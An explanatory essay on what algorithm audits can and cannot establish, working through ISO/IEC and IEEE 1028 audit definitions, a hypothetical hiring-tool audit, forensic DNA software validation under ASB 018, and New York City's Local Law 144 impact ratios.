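# Can an algorithm audit establish that a system is adequate or safe?

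## What an audit is and what it would have to show

An algorithm audit is an independent examination of an automated system, or of the way a company builds and runs it, against stated criteria. Auditors have examined hiring software, facial recognition, the scores that courts use to predict reoffending and, more recently, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Readers of audit reports often want to know more than whether the system met the criteria. An employer wants to know whether hiring software picks good candidates, and a regulator wants to know whether it harms anyone. People disagree about how far an audit can answer these questions, partly because they use the word "audit" loosely.

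*Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary standard from ISO and IEC, defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. Auditors need those requirements before they start to know what information to collect.

Writers on AI mostly keep this core and add to it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also centre the definition on predetermined criteria. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, add that an audit must have a named target and aim to hold someone accountable, so they do not count a study of a prototype that nobody uses. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, let an auditor check a company's own statements about its systems as well as its compliance with standards.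 *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), however, narrows "audit" to examining the technology and uses "assurance" for examining technology and process together.

### An invented hiring tool, and the neighbours of an audit

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks them. An employer hiring warehouse supervisors receives 1,000 applications, runs the tool and interviews the highest-ranked applicants.

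Running the tool on those applications and recording whom it places near the top is a test. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, testing determines one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. The result is a measurement, which the tester need not compare with any requirement. In a later review, someone considers whether the evidence-gathering was suitable and sufficient for deciding if the tool meets its requirements. Finally, in certification, an independent body issues a statement that the tool has been shown to meet them. If the vendor issues the statement itself, it is called a declaration. An audit can find that a tool fails to meet requirements, whereas a certificate is issued only for a favourable result, which is one reason to ask for the audit report behind it. ISO/IEC also warns that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

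"Verification" and "validation" are more confusing terms because sources define them differently. To engineers, verification usually means checking that the builders followed the specification, and validation means checking that the product suits its use. If the specification requires the tool to ignore names and photographs, verification means confirming that it ignores them, and validation means finding out whether the people it ranks highly make good supervisors. ISO/IEC distinguishes the terms slightly differently, applying verification to the truth of claims about what has already happened and validation to the plausibility of claims about an intended future use. The weaker standard for validation is appropriate because nobody can observe future use. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" more broadly, for confirming any specific claim, such as how much computing power was used in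 training.

Even a thoroughly auditable system can fail every audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to undergo independent assessment, which depends on things like documentation, logs and traceable data.

### First, second and third parties

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) sorts audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself or has someone do so on its behalf. Customers and others with an interest in the organisation conduct second-party audits. Independent organisations, such as certifiers and government agencies, conduct third-party audits. For the hiring tool, the three auditors would be the vendor's staff, an employer thinking of buying the tool, and a certification body. An outside consultant who works under the vendor's control still counts as a first-party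 auditor.

AI researchers use the same terms differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, classes contractors as second-party auditors and reserves "third party" for people with no contractual relationship to the company. An auditor whom the vendor pays but does not control is therefore a third party under ISO/IEC's definition but a second party under the survey's. Cen and Alur would call this auditor "external", while Birhane and colleagues would call it "internal" because it has a contract with the vendor.

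Pymetrics, a company that sells candidate screening, hired two researchers, Wilson and Mislove, who examined its code and tested the system on deliberately biased data. The company then marketed the study as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit". *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts that many researchers objected in an open letter, because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the funding alone would not have ruled out the label, but the co-authorship is harder to reconcile with it. Readers who want to judge an audit's independence therefore have to find out who paid for it, who controlled the work and who wrote it up, because the label does not include that information.

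### From criteria to conclusion

Whoever conducts it, an audit runs through the same chain, and ISO defines each link.

The criteria are the requirements that the auditor compares the evidence against. They can be as vague as a set of ethical principles or as precise as the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose the auditor of the hiring tool uses this rule to compare men and women. Auditors of real hiring tools measure similar quantities. For example, New York City's Local Law 144, as Cen and Alur describe it, requires an independent auditor to test hiring tools for disparate impact before first use and every year after.

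The scope of an audit is what it covers, including the activities and the period. Here the scope is version 3 of the tool, as used for the supervisor vacancy between January and June.

The evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information that is verifiable and relevant to the criteria. Auditors generally work from samples. The 2018 edition of the ISO guidelines attributed this to an audit's finite time and resources. In this case, the employer's log shows that 120 of 600 male applicants and 68 of 400 female applicants reached the interview stage.

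An auditor produces a finding by evaluating evidence against criteria. The selection rates are 120/600 = 20% for men and 68/400 = 17% for women. The ratio is 17/20 = 0.85, which is above 0.8, so the finding is conformity.

The conclusion is the overall result the auditor reaches after considering the audit's objectives and all the findings. A careful conclusion would be that version 3 met the four-fifths rule for sex on this vacancy in this half-year.

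Each step in an audit limits the ones after it. Suppose the auditor notices that the tool gives a low rank to anyone with a gap in their employment history, but none of the audit criteria cover this. Under ISO's definition, the observation is not audit evidence. Under the guidelines, findings can still lead an auditor to identify risks or improvements, and a conscientious auditor would mention the low rankings, but the verdict on conformity would stay the same.

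What an audit can show therefore depends heavily on its criteria, which are unsettled in AI. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the research literature, counted more than 28 auditing approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the count reflects a young research field more than commercial practice. Still, saying that a system passed an audit conveys very little information unless the criteria are also given.

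### Four claims about the same tool

Readers tend to draw one of four conclusions from a favourable audit report. They differ in how much someone would have to show.

| Claim | What it means for the hiring tool | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool conforms to the criteria | Women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's, or the reverse | Selection records |
| The tool is adequate for its use | The people it ranks highly do the job better than those the employer would otherwise have chosen | Job performance, including that of some people the tool ranked low |
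| Its risk is below a stated level | Fewer than 1 in 200 qualified applicants lose an interview through the tool's errors | Error rates under the real conditions of use |
| The tool is safe, without qualification | No employer's use of it, now or later, harms anyone | No finite body of evidence |

Adequacy is much harder to show than conformance. The employer has no performance data on the applicants it turned away, so it cannot tell from its own records whether the tool rejected better people than the ones it chose.

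The two claims about harm need more definition. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where the tolerable level is whatever a society accepts in a given context. An auditor can measure the tool against a limit of 1 in 200, but can't conclude that it is safe until someone has decided whether that limit is acceptable, which is a judgement about values and costs. The guide defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. An applicant who unfairly loses an interview has typically suffered none of these, so an auditor of hiring software must first say which harms count.

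The guide effectively rules out calling a product safe without qualification. All products carry some residual risk, and the public is likely to misread "safe" as a promise that there is none. The guide advises replacing the word with the objective where possible, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet".

Evidence that supports one claim may not support the next. For example, a system can conform to a rule without being adequate for its purpose. A tool that shuffled the applications at random would, over a large enough pool, select men and women at nearly equal rates. It would meet the four-fifths rule and still be useless to the employer, because the rule concerns selection rates, which contain no information about who can run a warehouse.

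Suppose the employer has good evidence that the tool improves its hiring on average. The tool might still rank every applicant who uses screen-reading software at the bottom, because their forms arrive with blank fields. If there are few such applicants, they will barely affect the average. One could reasonably call a tool with this defect inadequate, but then good average performance would not be enough to show that a tool is adequate.

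Finally, a limit on risk holds only for the harms the auditor counted and the use the auditor studied. If an employer used the same tool to decide whom to dismiss, the limit would not cover that use or its harms.

The claims are ranked by difficulty, and none strictly implies another. For example, a tool that recruiters ignore poses little risk but is inadequate, and a tool can fail a criterion about paperwork and still select excellent supervisors.

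An audit can support a stronger claim if that claim is written into its criteria. The definition of an audit permits this, since ISO/IEC allows requirements to be general as well as detailed. An auditor could take as the criterion that the tool must choose better supervisors than the employer's old procedure did, and a favourable finding would then support adequacy directly. The limits of a given audit therefore seem to come from its criteria and evidence, and auditing as such is not limited to showing conformance. Someone would still have to define "better" in measurable terms and collect the job-performance data. Even then, the audit could not establish unqualified safety, because no auditor can examine every future use.

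### The definition enters AI work

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), by a team from Google and the nonprofit Partnership on AI, was an early attempt at such wider criteria. It starts from IEEE 1028, a software engineering standard that defines an audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance of software products and processes" to regulations, specifications and the like. In the team's scheme, a company's employees instead audit a product before launch for conformance to the ethical principles the company has declared. The team chose this because a reliable system can still do harm, as when a power plant produces electricity without interruption but pollutes the whole time.

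Their procedure has five stages:

1. Scoping. The auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could affect, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
2. Mapping. They record who is building what, interview those people, and begin a list of ways the system could fail.
3. Artifact collection. They gather the documents that should exist, such as descriptions of the training data and of the model's intended uses.
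4. Testing. They try to provoke the failures on the list and rate each by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the declared principles, agree a plan of repairs with the engineers and write the report.

Raji and colleagues worked through audits of two hypothetical products. One was a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The audit found that it worked less well for some groups of customers. More varied training data and an opt-in screen might fix this, and the company could then go ahead. The other product was a tool for screening reports of child abuse, where a missed case may lead to a child's death and a false alarm may separate a family. After that audit, the company might delay or cancel the project.

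The framework covers much more than conformance in the narrow sense, including intended use, affected people and severity of harm. But it does not provide the numerical threshold that a claim about risk needs. Raji and colleagues asked how close to parity is close enough when a classifier works less well for one group than another. Safety engineers usually set a threshold for tolerable risk, and the team thought something similar could be developed for ethical harms, but they did not propose one.

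Raji and colleagues also acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and that an audit can turn into a way of protecting its reputation. They pointed out that a company's own audit is only one of several checks it has to pass in aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals, which are regulated industries where internal audits have helped to control risk.

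## What IEEE 1028 and other audit standards promise

Software engineers wrote procedures for auditing software long before anyone audited a hiring algorithm. Raji and colleagues took their starting definition of an audit from one of these, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard IEEE 1028. The standard is unusually exact about what an audit delivers, which is less than many readers of AI audits expect.

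According to IEEE's (2008) summary, the latest edition of IEEE 1028 defines five types of review and audit and gives procedures for carrying out each one. It doesn't give a procedure for deciding whether a review or audit is necessary, or specify what anyone should do with the results.

### Three editions, inactive since 2019

IEEE (1989) numbered the first edition 1028-1988, after the year its board approved it. Writers cite the second edition as both 1997 and 1998, because the board approved it in December 1997 and IEEE (1998) numbered it by the following year. That edition dropped "audits" from its title, although audits remained one of the five types. The third edition, from August 2008, restored the word.

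IEEE 1028 became "inactive-reserved" in November 2019. IEEE gives this administrative status to standards that have gone ten years without a revision. Nobody is keeping the procedures up to date, though the status does not imply that anyone found them faulty. An auditor who follows the standard now is using procedures that engineers settled in 2008 with conventional software in mind.

### Five procedures

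The 2008 edition has a chapter for each of the five procedures. A vendor that applied all five to the applicant-ranking tool would examine quite different things in each.

| Procedure | What it examines | Applied to the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Management review | Progress, plans, schedules and how well management's methods work | Is version 3 on schedule, and does the project need more staff? |
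| Technical review | Whether a product suits its intended use, and where it departs from its specification | Will ranking applicants on these features help an employer find good supervisors? |
| Inspection | Defects in a piece of work, which trained colleagues look for by a set method | Does the code that scores employment history contain mistakes? |
| Walk-through | A piece of work that its author presents to colleagues for questions and comments | The programmer explains the scoring code, and the team points out problems |
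| Audit | Conformance of products and processes to stated criteria | Does version 3 ignore names and photographs, as the specification requires? |

*Process Based Unification for Multi-Model Software Process Improvement* (2014), a study of how companies can combine several quality standards, found that the five procedure chapters in IEEE 1028 share the same structure. Each chapter begins with the procedure's purpose, the responsibilities of the people involved and the inputs they need. It then gives entry criteria, including an authorisation and an event that triggers the review. The steps that follow are planning, preparation, examination and any rework or follow-up. Each chapter ends with exit criteria, which define when the review is complete, and a minimum set of outputs.

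Some of the instructions are detailed. In an inspection, a recorder must list every anomaly with its location, description and classification. If the participants disagree about whether something is an anomaly, the recorder logs it anyway and they settle the question at the end of the meeting. The list is mandatory, but a count of anomalies by category is only recommended. Two teams that follow these rules should at least produce records that a third person can compare.

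IEEE 1028 calls a review "systematic" if a team takes part, follows a documented procedure and documents the results. The standard covers only systematic reviews, though it does not discourage nonsystematic ones.

### Conformance in one procedure, suitability in another

The 1997 edition of IEEE 1028 defined an audit as an independent examination to assess compliance with "specifications, standards, contractual agreements, or other criteria". Its statement of an audit's purpose listed regulations, standards, guidelines, plans and procedures. The 2008 wording, which Raji and colleagues quote, adds specifications to that list. Neither the definition nor the statements of purpose mention whether the software is suitable for its intended use.

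The technical review addresses that question. In the 1997 wording, a team of qualified people examines "the suitability of the software product for its intended use". The team also looks for departures from specifications and may recommend alternatives. The 2008 statement of purpose still makes suitability part of the technical review. It is quoted in *Chapter 10*, the software quality chapter of SWEBOK, a guide to what software engineers are expected to know.

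The two procedures also differ in who carries them out. According to SWEBOK, engineering staff conduct technical reviews, while people independent of the development team conduct audits. Under IEEE 1028, therefore, people close to the product normally judge its adequacy, and the independent people have a narrower task. Someone who wants an independent judgement of adequacy would have to combine the two, for example by hiring outsiders to run a technical review. The 1997 edition allows a limited version of this, since customer or user representatives may take part.

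SWEBOK also describes reviews and audits as static, meaning that the people conducting them do not execute any software. AI auditors mostly ignore this distinction. In SWEBOK's terms, Wilson and Mislove were testing pymetrics's hiring system when they ran it on deliberately biased data. An auditor following IEEE 1028 could still examine the records of such a test. The standard's 1997 edition lists 32 examples of products an auditor might examine. Most are documents such as plans, contracts and specifications, but the list also includes data and test data.

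Some software auditors assess adequacy as well as conformance, but only the adequacy of the development process. SWEBOK describes "process assurance" audits, in which auditors check that a company's development processes are "adequate, efficient and effective for their intended purpose" and comply with laws and contracts. SWEBOK also warns that it is not simple to determine whether a process can consistently turn out products of the desired quality. The vendor of the ranking tool might have an excellent procedure for reviewing code and still have chosen features that do not predict who will make a good supervisor.

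### Who does what in an audit

The 1997 edition gives an audit five roles.

- The initiator decides that an audit is needed, sets its purpose and scope, specifies the criteria and chooses the auditors. Afterwards the initiator decides on follow-up and distributes the report.
- The lead auditor prepares the plan, manages the team and answers for whether the audit does what it set out to do.
- The recorder keeps a written record of the anomalies and action items, and of whatever the team decides or recommends.
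- The auditors examine the products named in the plan, write down their observations and recommend corrective actions. A single auditor may be enough.
- The audited organisation provides a liaison and all the information the auditors request, and should carry out the corrective actions afterwards.

IEEE 1028 requires the lead auditor and the auditors to be free from bias. But the initiator, who has most of the power over what the audit can find, may be a manager in the audited organisation, a customer, a user representative or a third party. When the initiator is a manager in the audited organisation, an independent auditor can be working to criteria that the organisation picked for itself. A reader judging how much the result is worth therefore needs to know who the initiator was.

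### The standard as a subroutine

IEEE's published overview of the 2008 edition recommends thinking of IEEE 1028 as a subroutine, which is a piece of code that a larger program calls to do one job. The program passes it inputs and gets back a result.

The overview's example of a caller is IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation. Engineers follow IEEE 1012 until they reach an instruction to carry out a review, then turn to IEEE 1028 for the procedure. The caller supplies the requirements and quality attributes that the software should have, which IEEE compares to the parameters of a subroutine. The reviewers typically return a list of anomalies and a list of action items. The engineers then go back to IEEE 1012 to decide what to do about them, because resolving them is the caller's responsibility. A company can also use IEEE 1028 without a companion standard, and its management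 then decides what happens before and after the review.

IEEE 1028 therefore contains no check on whether the criteria are good enough. If whoever calls for the audit supplies weak requirements, competent auditors will accurately report conformance to those weak requirements. The standard also does not require any particular action in response to a finding. A company can receive a long list of anomalies, decide to accept all of them, and still have followed the standard. Its users can even depart from the procedures, provided they specify the deviations they intend.

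IEEE had similarly limited the standard from the start. It describes the 1988 edition as leaving it to local policy whether any particular review or audit was needed.

The engineers assumed that someone else would deal with the questions the audit left open. SWEBOK describes verification and validation as covering whether the requirements are correct and complete, and whether the product satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. A company that follows both standards therefore examines adequacy, but outside the audit.

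US nuclear regulation requires more of an audit than IEEE 1028 does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software*, a guide to software in the safety systems of nuclear power plants, endorses IEEE 1012 and IEEE 1028 together, with clarifications and exceptions. An earlier guide from the Commission cites a rule that periodic audits must verify compliance with the plant's quality assurance programme and also determine whether the programme is effective. The second requirement goes beyond conformance, and so beyond IEEE 1028's definition of an audit.

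AI audits are often not part of a larger process that checks the requirements beforehand and deals with anomalies afterwards. When a vendor commissions an audit of its ranking tool and publishes the report, an employer sees only the audit's results and may not know whether anyone did these things.

### The ranking tool goes through an audit

Suppose the employer wants an audit of the ranking tool before renewing its contract with the vendor. The head of personnel, as initiator, authorises the audit, and the approaching renewal is the event that prompts it. She takes three criteria from the contract. The tool must ignore names and photographs, its log must record the software version for every ranking, and its results must meet the four-fifths rule for men and women. She limits the scope to version 3 and the supervisor vacancy between January and June, and hires two auditors with no ties to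 the vendor.

The lead auditor writes a plan and lists the material the team needs. The vendor appoints a liaison, who hands over the specification, the source code and the vendor's test records. The employer supplies the log of 1,000 applications.

The auditors read the code and find that the score does not use the name and photograph fields. They calculate the selection rates from the log and get the same ratio as before, 0.85, which meets the four-fifths rule. They check 100 of the 1,000 log entries and find that 3 have no version number. The auditor acting as recorder enters this as an anomaly, and the team recommends that the vendor repair the logging. The report, which goes to the head of personnel, lists two criteria as met and one as not met.

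She could make the renewal conditional on the repair, decide that 3 missing version numbers don't matter, or do nothing with the report. The 1997 edition of IEEE 1028 recommends that the vendor carry out corrective actions, but she decides on any follow-up, and the standard sets no threshold for that decision.

Suppose the specification requires the tool to lower the rank of anyone with a gap in their employment history. If the head of personnel made conformance to the specification a criterion, the auditors would confirm that the code does this and record it as conforming. A technical review team that included a warehouse manager would be much more likely to ask whether the rule helps to find good supervisors. The auditors might well have the same doubt, but IEEE 1028 leaves it to the technical review to settle.

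### ISO 19011 and evidence from samples

ISO 19011, the guidelines that supplied the definitions of criteria, evidence and findings, covers audits of management systems, which are the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run itself. ISO published the current fourth edition in May 2026 to replace the 2018 edition, and the main changes concern remote auditing.

The guidelines state much more explicitly than IEEE 1028 that auditors see only part of the evidence. In ISO's January 2025 draft of the new edition, an auditor tells the audited company's managers at the closing meeting that the evidence came from a sample, which may not fully represent how well the company's processes work. The written report should mention the same risk.

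How much anyone can infer from the sample depends on how the auditors chose it. The draft describes two methods. In judgement-based sampling, the auditors use their experience to choose items, perhaps from the parts of the log where they expect trouble. This can be a good way to find problems, but according to the draft, the uncertainty in the findings can't be estimated statistically. In statistical sampling, the auditors select items by a method based on probability and decide in advance how much risk of a misleading sample they will accept. A sampling risk of 5% corresponds to a confidence level of 95%.

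For the ranking tool, what auditors can conclude from 3 incomplete entries out of 100 depends considerably on how they chose the 100. If they drew the entries at random, the share of incomplete entries in the whole log is probably between 1% and 8%, at 95% confidence. If they picked entries that looked suspicious, they know that at least 3 are incomplete but can't estimate the total. The draft's advice to document the sampling method matters because readers couldn't tell these cases apart from the count alone.

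ISO's guidelines also go further than IEEE 1028 in considering results. The draft warns auditors not to focus on the individual clauses of a standard and lose sight of what the management system is meant to achieve. Auditors should consider the system's effectiveness, which ISO defines as the extent to which the organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. This takes an audit somewhat beyond checking paperwork, but the organisation largely chooses those activities and results itself. If the vendor's stated objective is to answer every customer complaint within a week, an auditor can find the system effective without learning anything about the quality of the rankings.

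The draft is close to IEEE 1028 on what happens after the audit. Recommendations are not binding, and the audited company usually decides on corrective actions and carries them out. The draft adds that someone should verify that the company completed these actions and that they worked, possibly during a later audit.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006

ISO and IEC applied the management-system approach to AI in ISO/IEC 42001, which they published in December 2023. To conform, an organisation must have an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI systems, assess their effects on people and society, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It must also set criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The standard does not supply those criteria, and it contains no minimum accuracy or maximum error rate for any AI system.

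An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the vendor of the ranking tool would therefore be evidence that the vendor has a working process for considering how its tool might harm applicants. This is useful because a vendor without such a process is more likely to miss problems. But an employer could not learn from the certificate how often the tool ranks a good applicant too low, or whether the vendor's idea of an acceptable error rate resembles the employer's.

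ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and adds requirements specific to AI, such as the knowledge auditors need. *Certification bodies* audit companies against ISO standards, and an *accreditation body* examines the certification bodies. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) gives Japan's national accreditation body as an example.

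These layers address a weakness in AI auditing, where almost anyone can call themselves an auditor. An employer has more reason to trust a certificate if a competent body issued it and another body checked the first one's competence. But the certificate still concerns the vendor's management system. The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore prohibits certified companies from putting the certification mark on a product or using it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms.

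### The case for a modest claim

There is a good case for keeping an audit's claim this small. Two auditors working separately will almost certainly agree on whether a log entry has a version number. They might disagree on whether the tool is good at finding supervisors, because they may have different ideas of what a supervisor does. ISO treats this kind of agreement as a central aim in its 2026 guidelines, where the principles of auditing are intended partly to ensure that auditors who work independently "reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances". An employer comparing three vendors needs this agreement, because otherwise the differences between the reports may come from the auditors rather than the tools.

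Raji and colleagues give another reason for a fixed procedure. People are often sceptical of audits because they depend on human judgement, and companies can dismiss a result they dislike by attacking the method. They cite international tax compliance surveys that found a fixed and vetted audit method was one of the most effective ways to get companies to respect the results and pay what they owed. This evidence is encouraging but somewhat indirect, because the surveys concern whether companies accept audit results, and a company may accept a wrong result. Tax law also defines how much a company owes, so an auditor who establishes conformance has established nearly everything that matters, but no comparable rule defines how good a hiring tool has to be.

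A modest claim also leaves the decision about whether the tool is good enough to the people who should make it. The employer knows the job and is harmed by a bad hire, and applicants are harmed by an unfair rejection. An auditor who declared the tool "good enough" would be deciding for them without any obvious authority to do so.

These arguments seem right, but they depend on the audit being repeatable. ISO states agreement between auditors as an aim, which is not evidence that auditors achieve it. In its 2025 draft, ISO concedes that some clauses of management-system standards are hard to compare directly with a company's documents, and advises auditors to use professional judgement about whether the company has met the intent. Auditors are likely to agree least on those clauses. They can also agree about a criterion that has little to do with whether the system works.

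AI auditing is further from this ideal than software or management-system auditing. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, the review that found so few references to established standards in mostly proposed audits, also found that more than half of the documents it covered did not specify who the auditor should be. It concluded that the audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits. An employer who receives such an audit can't count on another auditor reaching the same result, and no one may have judged whether the tool suits the job.

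## How a system can meet the criteria and still be inadequate

Somebody has to choose an audit's criteria before it starts. Under IEEE 1028, whoever calls for the audit chooses them, but criteria for AI audits also come from professional bodies, governments and the systems' developers. The criteria may be so vague that almost any audit would find them met, or so narrow that they leave out whether the system does its job. A company that writes its own criteria may set them low.

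### A standard for DNA software

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) documents the vague criteria in ASB 018, a standard for auditing software that analyses DNA from crime scenes.

Crime-scene samples often contain DNA from several people. To find out whether a suspect is one of them, an analyst enters the sample's DNA profile, the suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people contributed into a computer program. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the sample's profile if the suspect contributed divided by its probability if a stranger did instead. A ratio of 1,000 means the profile is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, announced in March 2025 that 91 US laboratories were using it.

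A laboratory must carry out an internal validation study before it uses such software in real cases. Jin and colleagues treat these studies as audits, and in ISO's terms they are first-party audits, because each laboratory examines its own system. A study is supposed to identify the types of sample for which the laboratory has shown acceptable performance, for example mixtures of up to four people with at least a certain amount of DNA. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published requirements for these studies, ASB 018, in 2020.

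Jin and colleagues found five validation reports in the only central public collection that they knew of, although they would expect about 100 to exist. All five concerned STRmix. New York City's medical examiner produced two, and laboratories in Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County produced one each. The researchers checked each report against every requirement in the standard ASB 018 that contained the word "shall". Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the reading that was easiest to satisfy. They also worked out the standard's aims from its text and an accompanying factsheet. They then labelled passages in the reports by theme and compared the laboratories' practices with those aims at five stages of an audit.

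On this reading, all five reports complied with ASB 018. Taken together, they also fell short of its aims at every stage.

| Stage | Aim of the standard | What the reports contained |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with the analysts who use it | Two laboratories entered the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate |
| Criteria | State acceptable performance in advance | Maryland called false negative rates of up to 16% and false positive rates of up to 1.3% "as expected", but had never stated what it expected |
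| Measurement | Measure performance on many types of sample | All five tested accuracy only on samples from one person, which are among the easiest |
| Judgement | Decide which results are unacceptable and limit the software's use accordingly | None ruled out any type of sample because of the errors it had found |
| Reporting | Give outsiders enough detail to check the work | Reports described the mixtures as "varying" and often left out the range |

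Leaving analysts out of the tests probably hides many errors. In New York's 2021 report, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then excluded some people whose DNA was present. A laboratory that enters the correct number in its tests never sees these errors. According to the same report, a trained analyst would notice the odd output behind some false negatives and run the software again, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts do this.

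### The wording that allows it

ASB 018 requires validation studies to "address" four properties: accuracy, sensitivity (how reliably the software links true contributors to a sample), specificity (how reliably it excludes everyone else) and precision (how closely repeated runs agree). It sets no minimum performance for any of them and does not require the laboratory to set one.

Other terms in ASB 018 are just as loose. Laboratories must "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors, which an analyst can do by entering a wrong number and noting that the likelihood ratio changed. They must also perform "sufficient" studies, which on the most permissive reading means testing two samples. Maryland measured precision on a single four-person sample, while New York's 2021 study used eight samples with two to five contributors. The standard has no rule for deciding whether either number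 of samples was enough.

The standard also covers performance in one clause and the analyst's inputs in another, so a laboratory can satisfy both without measuring how the analyst's mistakes affect performance. Under the standard, validation determines the system's "limitations". These are limits on which samples the software should analyse, but that explanation appears only in the factsheet, and laboratories do not have to list the limits.

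Laboratories had finished three of the five reports before ASB 018 existed, and the 2021 report does not mention the standard. Jin and colleagues infer that laboratories could comply without changing their practice much. They ask whether the standard was meant to improve that practice or to legitimise it.

These results warrant caution. An accreditation body might read ASB 018 more strictly and fail some of the reports, and only Maryland's report claims compliance. The standards board never stated its aims, so the researchers had to infer them. Two of the five researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of evidence. They also did not test STRmix, which may perform well on most samples. But if such different amounts of testing can all count as compliant, a reader learns little about the software from compliance.

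### How courts use compliance

In US criminal cases, a judge may hold a hearing to decide whether evidence from the software is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Federal courts consider several factors, including whether standards exist that control how people use the technique. Jin and colleagues report that in *U.S. v. Anderson* (2023), a federal court in Pennsylvania found that the government had shown compliance with the relevant standards, including those of ASB 018's publisher. The court gave weight to compliance itself, concluding that this factor "weighs in favor of admissibility".

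Other judges have looked at what the validation studies found. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* (2024) and *U.S. v. Johnston* (2025), courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the limits set by the laboratories' own studies. In *U.S. v. Lewis* (2020), the court admitted some results and excluded others after a similar comparison. The courts could make these comparisons because they had the limits. A defence lawyer would find no such limits in any of the five reports in the study, even though each report could pass as compliant.

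### New York City's impact ratio

Vagueness is less of a problem in New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and gives auditors of hiring tools a formula. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, defines the impact ratio as

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

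The applicant-ranking tool selected 17% of women and 20% of men, so the women's impact ratio is 0.85 and the men's is 1. The auditor must also calculate impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity.

If a tool scores applicants, the auditor instead uses each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group with a score above the median. Suppose 306 of the 600 men and 194 of the 400 women score above the median. The scoring rates are 51% and 48.5%, and the ratio rises to 0.95. But the employer interviewed only the top 188 applicants, so the ratio is based on a cut-off the employer never used. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of mismatch between measure and use among the law's main weaknesses.

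A tool can do well on either ratio without picking good workers. If someone replaced each person on the interview list with an applicant of the same sex whom the tool had rejected, the impact ratio would still be 0.85.

In one of DCWP's examples, an employer uses a tool to score applicants for "culture fit", and the auditor reports an impact ratio of 0.82 for women and 0.58 for white applicants. The audit contains what the rule requires, even though nobody has asked whether "culture fit" predicts job performance.

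The ratio of 0.58 does not break Local Law 144 either. The law requires employers to report the ratios but sets no minimum (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). A ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, may still attract a lawsuit or attention from a federal agency. Some news outlets nevertheless reported that the law made companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist" (recounted in Gerchick and colleagues).

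The formula also leaves open which applicants to count together. DCWP lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) examines the effect of pooling, using data on 4.2 million applications to jobs that used pymetrics, the vendor whose "third-party audit" drew objections from researchers. The data run from 2018 to 2022, before the law took effect. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The study also calculated the ratio separately for each of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants. In 10.6% of these positions, it was below 0.8 by more than chance would explain. The study did not measure whether pymetrics's scores, which come from online games, predict success at work.

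Pooling the stages of hiring can have a similar effect. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found no significant gap overall. Women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired. But their impact ratio for being shortlisted was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.758 for full-time jobs.

### What employers published

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. Only 11 employers had published both.

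These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. A tool falls under Local Law 144 only if the employer relies on its output alone, weights the output more than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition. Two employers could use the same tool, and only the one that gives it more weight would need an audit. Outsiders who find no report therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

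The published results looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. This may be partly because employers with bad results kept them private. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

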